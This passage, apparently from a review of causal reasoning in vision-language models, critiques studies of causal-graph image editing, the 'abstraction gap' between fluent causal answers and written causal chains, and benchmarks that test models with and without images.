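The edited images contain more of the expected values than those from the older methods and change less overall, though the lead for everyday scenes is small and reported without error margins. These results do not test whether the graph is correct, because the expected values come from the graph itself. If an arrow is wrong and the image model faithfully draws its effect, the edit still counts as a success. The older methods also received a description containing all the new values, so the comparison mainly tests the masks and the separate adjustments. A test of the arrows would run the same editor with some of them removed or reversed and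 judge the images against what would really have changed.

### Evidence about the scene or about the training text

A photograph of a woman with wet hair in the rain doesn't show that the rain wet her hair. Even a million such photographs would show only association, the first rung of Pearl's ladder, so if a model draws an arrow from rain to wet hair, the arrow must come largely from what it learned in training. People also rely on prior knowledge when they look at a single picture, and much of what they have written about rain is correct. But the arrow is evidence about scenes of this kind, and it may be wrong about this woman if she has just climbed out of a pool.

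Komanduri and Wu partly accept this. They rely on a conjecture by other researchers that large models learn causal facts but not physical mechanisms, and they claim only that the graphs are plausible. *Diagnosing Causal Reasoning in Vision-Language Models via Structured Relevance Graphs* (2026) makes the outside knowledge explicit by including in its graphs assumptions that can't be inferred from the image alone, such as that certain clothes indicate a wedding.

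Hoang and Hasan (2026), in *The Abstraction Gap in Vision-Language Causal Reasoning*, tested whether models that explain causes fluently can also write them down as a structure. They used 500 photographs and questions at Pearl's three levels. One question asks what a strong wind would do to the umbrellas on a beach. In one condition the model simply answers. In the other it first writes a chain, such as "strong wind → force on umbrellas → umbrellas topple". GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded answers and chains from 0 to 10, and people who graded a sample for two of the models found the same pattern. The abstraction gap is

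(text score − chain score) / text score

The table averages the scores for interventions and counterfactuals.

| Model | Text alone | Chain | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT | 8.0 | 7.7 | 0.03 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 8.1 | 4.0 | 0.50 |
| InternVL2 | 7.3 | 3.2 | 0.57 |
| LLaVA-CoT | 3.9 | 1.3 | 0.67 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 6.9 | 2.1 | 0.70 |
| LLaVA-RLHF | 6.8 | 1.1 | 0.84 |
| CogVLM2 | 8.2 | 1.0 | 0.88 |
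| mPLUG-Owl2 | 7.1 | 0.6 | 0.92 |

Hoang and Hasan conclude that fluent causal language can hide a lack of structural understanding. But some of the gap probably comes from the task format. CogVLM2 wrote ordinary text instead of a chain in 81% of cases, and LLaVA-RLHF left 76% blank. When the models could answer before writing the chain, Qwen-VL-Chat's gap fell from 0.50 to 0.14, though MiniGPT-4's was still 0.54. Training on 45,000 examples, most of them with chains, helped Qwen-VL-Chat but lowered MiniGPT-4's chain scores.

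The gap can also be closed. It was 0.31 for Qwen3-VL, the model family Komanduri and Wu use to draw their graphs, but practically zero for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model. Chains are an easier task than graphs, though, because they have no branches. *CauSight* (2025) trained a model on more than 32,000 images annotated with causal graphs. The model scored 21 percentage points higher than GPT-4.1 and more than three times as high, so GPT-4.1 scored roughly 10% or less.

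A good chain does not show that the model drew its knowledge from the image. Anyone can work out what wind does to umbrellas from the question alone, and the study did not include a condition without the image. GPT-4o wrote the reference chains, so a high score may partly reflect expectations that the models share with it. The researchers also did not alter a chain to see whether the answer changed accordingly, which a test of faithfulness would need.

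*CCRV-Bench* (2026) tested models with and without the images. Without them, the average score fell from 84.1% to 56.1% on a measure called raw L3, and from 81.6% to 22.7% on another called DCR. The images clearly matter, but the models could answer many questions from the wording and general knowledge, or by guessing. When the researchers supplied the relevant causal content in writing, still without the images, DCR rose to 83.8%. The models can therefore use a causal relation they are given, which is different from finding it in a picture.

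Scenes that contradict what usually happens would separate the two sources better. For example, a graphics program could show balloons before and after inflation in three versions, with rubber that turns paler, turns darker or keeps its colour. A model that draws the same arrow from size to colour in all three is relying on its prior knowledge of balloons.
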